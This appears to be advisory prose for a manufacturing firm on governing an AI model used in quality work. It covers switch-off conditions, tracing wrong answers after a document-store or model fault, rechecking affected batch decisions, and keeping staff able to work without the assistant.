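The firm should decide in advance when to switch the assistant off and who may do so, including overnight. These conditions should be specific, because a manager with a backlog will find reasons to keep using the assistant if they are vague. One wrong answer that could have affected a product is a good reason to suspend the function that produced it until someone understands the cause.

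Switching the assistant off prevents new errors but does not correct earlier ones. Suppose a change to the document store on 1 September brings back a superseded press instruction, and someone notices on 13 November. At 50 questions a day, staff have asked about 2,700 questions in those 54 working days. If the system stored the retrieved passages, the firm can search for every exchange that included the old instruction, which may be only 30. Some of the 30 will have links to deviation reports or procedures. The rest matter too, because an answer may have led an operator not to file a report.

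A fault in the model is harder to trace, because the firm can't find the affected answers by looking for a particular passage. It would have to search by type of question and date, then check a random sample of the remaining exchanges to see whether the search missed any affected answers. If staff pasted answers into reports without keeping the exchange, the firm may have to recheck every report from the period.

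People should redo the affected decisions from the original evidence, without using the assistant's summary. They should start with batches still in the warehouse, because the firm can hold them, then move to batches on the market, where a wrong decision may lead to a recall. The firm should keep the assistant's records after cancelling the subscription.

The plant also has to keep working in the meantime, so staff need to be able to find the approved procedures and search old deviations themselves. A day each quarter without the assistant would show whether they can still do both, and how many more people the quality department would need if the assistant were unavailable for a month.
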